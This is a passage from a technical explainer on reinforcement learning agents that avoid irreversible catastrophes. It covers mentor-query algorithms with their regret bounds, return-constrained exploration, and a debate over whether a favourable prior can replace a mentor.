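The agents so far rely on Bayesian beliefs, which are hard to compute when there are many hypotheses. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) instead uses a measure of distance between situations. At each step, the agent sees an input of n numbers and either acts or asks the mentor. The payoff of an action is the probability that it doesn't cause a catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm, so the product of the payoffs is the probability of getting through all T steps without one. The agent never observes the payoffs. Its regret is the mentor's product minus its own.

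The central assumption is local generalization. If the agent applies the mentor's action for one input to a second input at distance r, the payoff differs from that of the mentor's action for the second input by at most Lr, for some constant L. The agent can therefore apply what it learns in one situation to a similar one with little loss.

This assumption is not enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the number of queries grows more slowly than T, the worst-case regret approaches 1, even with a mentor who never causes a catastrophe. They divide the inputs from 0 to 1 into many short sections and choose the safe action separately for each, so a query in one section provides no information about the others. The wrong action does no harm at the edge of a section and the most harm in the middle.

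Suppose there are 10,000 sections, L is 1, and the agent makes 1,000 queries in a million steps. It must guess in at least 9,000 sections and will be wrong in about half of them. Each wrong action has on average only a 1/40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, but the agent takes about 450,000 of them. It avoids catastrophe with probability e^(−11.25), or about 1 in 77,000.

The construction needs a mentor whose policy can change arbitrarily from one section to the next. The positive result assumes a simpler policy, from a known class with finite Littlestone dimension d. In such a class, a learner that is told the right answer after every guess can make at most d mistakes. Finite VC dimension, a weaker limit on complexity, is enough if the inputs don't concentrate too heavily in small regions.

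The agent predicts what the mentor would do, then looks for a similar past input where the mentor chose that action. If it finds one, it takes the action. Otherwise it asks the mentor. It also asks occasionally at random to improve its predictions. The predictions keep the number of mistakes low, and the comparison with past inputs limits the harm from each one. Up to logarithms, the regret is of order T^(−1/(2n + 1)), and the number of queries is of order T^((4n + 1)/(4n + 2)). Both the total risk that the agent adds to the mentor's and the share of steps on which it asks therefore go to zero as T grows.

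### Reward as well as survival

The 2024 paper closes by asking whether the same is possible in an MDP with traps, where the agent must also collect reward. The 2025 paper answers yes, even for infinitely many states. It compares the agent's total reward with that of a mentor who starts in the same state and then follows its own path. If the mentor goes to heaven and the agent to hell, the regret is T − 1. Up to logarithms, the regret and the number of queries are both of order

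T^((2n + 1)/(2n + 2)).

The proof splits the regret into two parts. One part comes from taking worse actions than the mentor would in the agent's own states, and the other from being in worse states than the mentor. For the second part, local generalization now applies to the transition probabilities. If the agent wrongly acts on a prediction in a state within distance r of a suitable example, the probabilities of the next states differ from those under the mentor's action by at most Lr. We can picture the agent and the mentor moving through the same states until a mistake separates them, which happens with probability at most Lr at each mistake. If they separate, the agent loses at most T.

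With n = 1, L = 1 and T = 10⁸, the agent treats a state as familiar within a distance of 1/10,000. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, it asks the mentor about a million times and makes about 100 mistakes. It diverges from the mentor with probability at most 100/10,000, or 1 per cent, so its regret is at most about a million, or 0.01 per step.

The guarantee weakens quickly as n grows, because the agent needs examples throughout the state space. Again ignoring constants, reducing the average regret to 0.1 takes 10^(2n + 2) steps, which is 10,000 for n = 1 but 10²² for n = 10. Plaut and colleagues call the bounds barely sublinear for large n. The agent must also measure distances between states perfectly, which amounts to always recognizing an unfamiliar situation. They describe this as a major open problem.

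The mentor may be suboptimal, but then the theorem only guarantees that the agent does about as well as the mentor. Kosoy's agent approaches the optimum even with a poor adviser, as long as that adviser is ε-sane. The regret bound in Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* depends on the number of hypotheses. Plaut and colleagues write that it grows linearly with the number of states, but the theorem contains no such factor, and Kosoy leaves bounds in terms of states to future work.

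### Exploring only where return is likely

In 2012, Moldovan and Abbeel proposed a method that needs no mentor. The agent explores only if it will probably be able to return to where it started. In effect, it tries to stay in a part of the environment where the conditions for diameter-based regret bounds hold, even though the environment as a whole may contain traps.

To apply this rule, the agent must estimate its chance of returning from a place it has never visited. Suppose it requires a 95 per cent chance and knows nothing about "quit" in state 2, so it considers each of the three states equally likely to come next. If it also believes it cannot return from state 3, it estimates its chance of returning as 2/3 and never tries the action. The agent can leave the states it knows only if it already has some knowledge of the states beyond them. For example, a robot might know from a camera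 and a model of its wheels that it can climb back up a slope.

A single return policy must also work in most of the environments the agent considers possible, weighted by their probability. It isn't enough for each environment to have some way back. Suppose a one-way door opens onto two paths, one leading home and the other over a cliff. There is a way back whichever path is safe, but an agent that can't tell the paths apart returns only half the time.

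The required probability of returning from an excursion also depends on how often the agent explores. If each excursion carries an independent 5 per cent risk of not returning, the agent survives 20 excursions with a probability of about 36 per cent. To survive 1,000 excursions with a probability of 95 per cent, it must return from each with a probability of about 99.995 per cent.

Even when the agent has perfect knowledge, the rule can reduce its reward, because the rule treats every irreversible step as a danger. In the environment where an agent can climb to better levels but never go back down, the rule keeps it at the first level. An agent following the rule would also never quit in the version where state 3 gives a reward of 1. Plaut and colleagues note that this approach has no regret bounds, and for a general environment with traps it couldn't have one that compares the agent with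 the best policy.

### Can a prior take the mentor's place?

Return-constrained exploration relies on the agent's prior beliefs to identify dangers. Researchers disagree about how well a prior could handle traps that nobody has encountered.

One side wants to keep a guarantee of learning. No agent can learn in all environments, so they look for a property that makes an environment or a prior favourable. One candidate is that dangers come in layers, so that exploring one layer safely provides enough knowledge to explore the next. A simple agent might run a risk of one in a million per step for 10,000 steps, or about 1 per cent in total. A more capable agent would then use the data to explore further at a lower risk per step. The total risk over all the layers must also stay small. Plaut and colleagues suggest a similar way to learn caution without a mentor. Someone who survives serious food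 poisoning, for example, may be more careful afterwards, although their model doesn't capture this.

Supporters of this view point out that evolution has experimented for billions of years without destroying all life. The first people to experiment with electricity and chemical reactions also knew too little to rule out disaster, and they could have made little progress without some optimism. Without optimism, an agent could get stuck as it does under a dogmatic prior, for example by never raising its left arm for fear of hell.

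Critics reply that most species have died out, and that the world contains traps that call for foresight rather than trial and error. For example, nobody can test theories of nuclear deterrence by starting wars. The other side answers that people already know enough from earlier layers to avoid such a war, and that a good learner would use this knowledge too. Critics object that learners with optimality guarantees may still test hypotheses they consider unlikely. If an agent using Thompson sampling assigns a constant 5 per cent probability to a hypothesis under which entering some trap is a good idea, it will more likely than not have entered the trap after 14 draws.

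The critics would keep both heaven-and-hell environments in the prior and give up the guarantee. An agent would then maximize expected reward under a prior that suits the actual world, where physical laws are the same everywhere, most effects stay local and fade, and small systems often resemble large ones. Evolution could have found such a prior by trying many. Their opponents answer that if a simple prior works so well in our world, that itself needs explaining. They add that local and fading effects make the world practically reversible for an agent that avoids drastic actions, which is a form of recoverability.

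One proposal for a favourable prior multiplies each environment's weight by e^(−βR), where β now measures optimism and R is an agent's regret in that environment when it uses the new prior. The prior must therefore be consistent with the behaviour it produces. The heaven-and-hell example illustrates this with β = 3 and original weights of 0.6 on environment A, where action a is right, and 0.4 on B. If the agent takes action a, its regret is 0 in A and 1 in B, so the new weights are about 0.97 and 0.03. An agent with these weights takes action a, as assumed.

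But the opposite belief is just as consistent. An agent that takes action b has a regret of 1 in A, which lowers the new weight of A to 0.07 and raises that of B to 0.93, and with these weights the agent takes action b. The rule makes the agent confident in either case, without new evidence about which action is right. Critics call such a prior a hack because it makes the agent assume that the world is favorable instead of giving it knowledge of how the world works.

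It is also hard to define a favourable prior without assuming that the agent can learn. If an environment counts as favourable whenever some basic policy avoids its traps, any class in which learning is possible qualifies, because the basic policy can be the learning algorithm. The condition adds something to the assumption of learnability only if it restricts the basic policy, for instance by limiting its computation.

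Whether a prior contains traps depends on how one divides it into environments. If a fair coin inside a single environment decides which first action leads to heaven, no policy has an expected value above 1/2, so neither action is a mistake. An agent that gives equal weight to environments A and B has the same expectations and faces the same choice, but its average regret is 1/2, because an agent that knew the true environment would have taken the right action.
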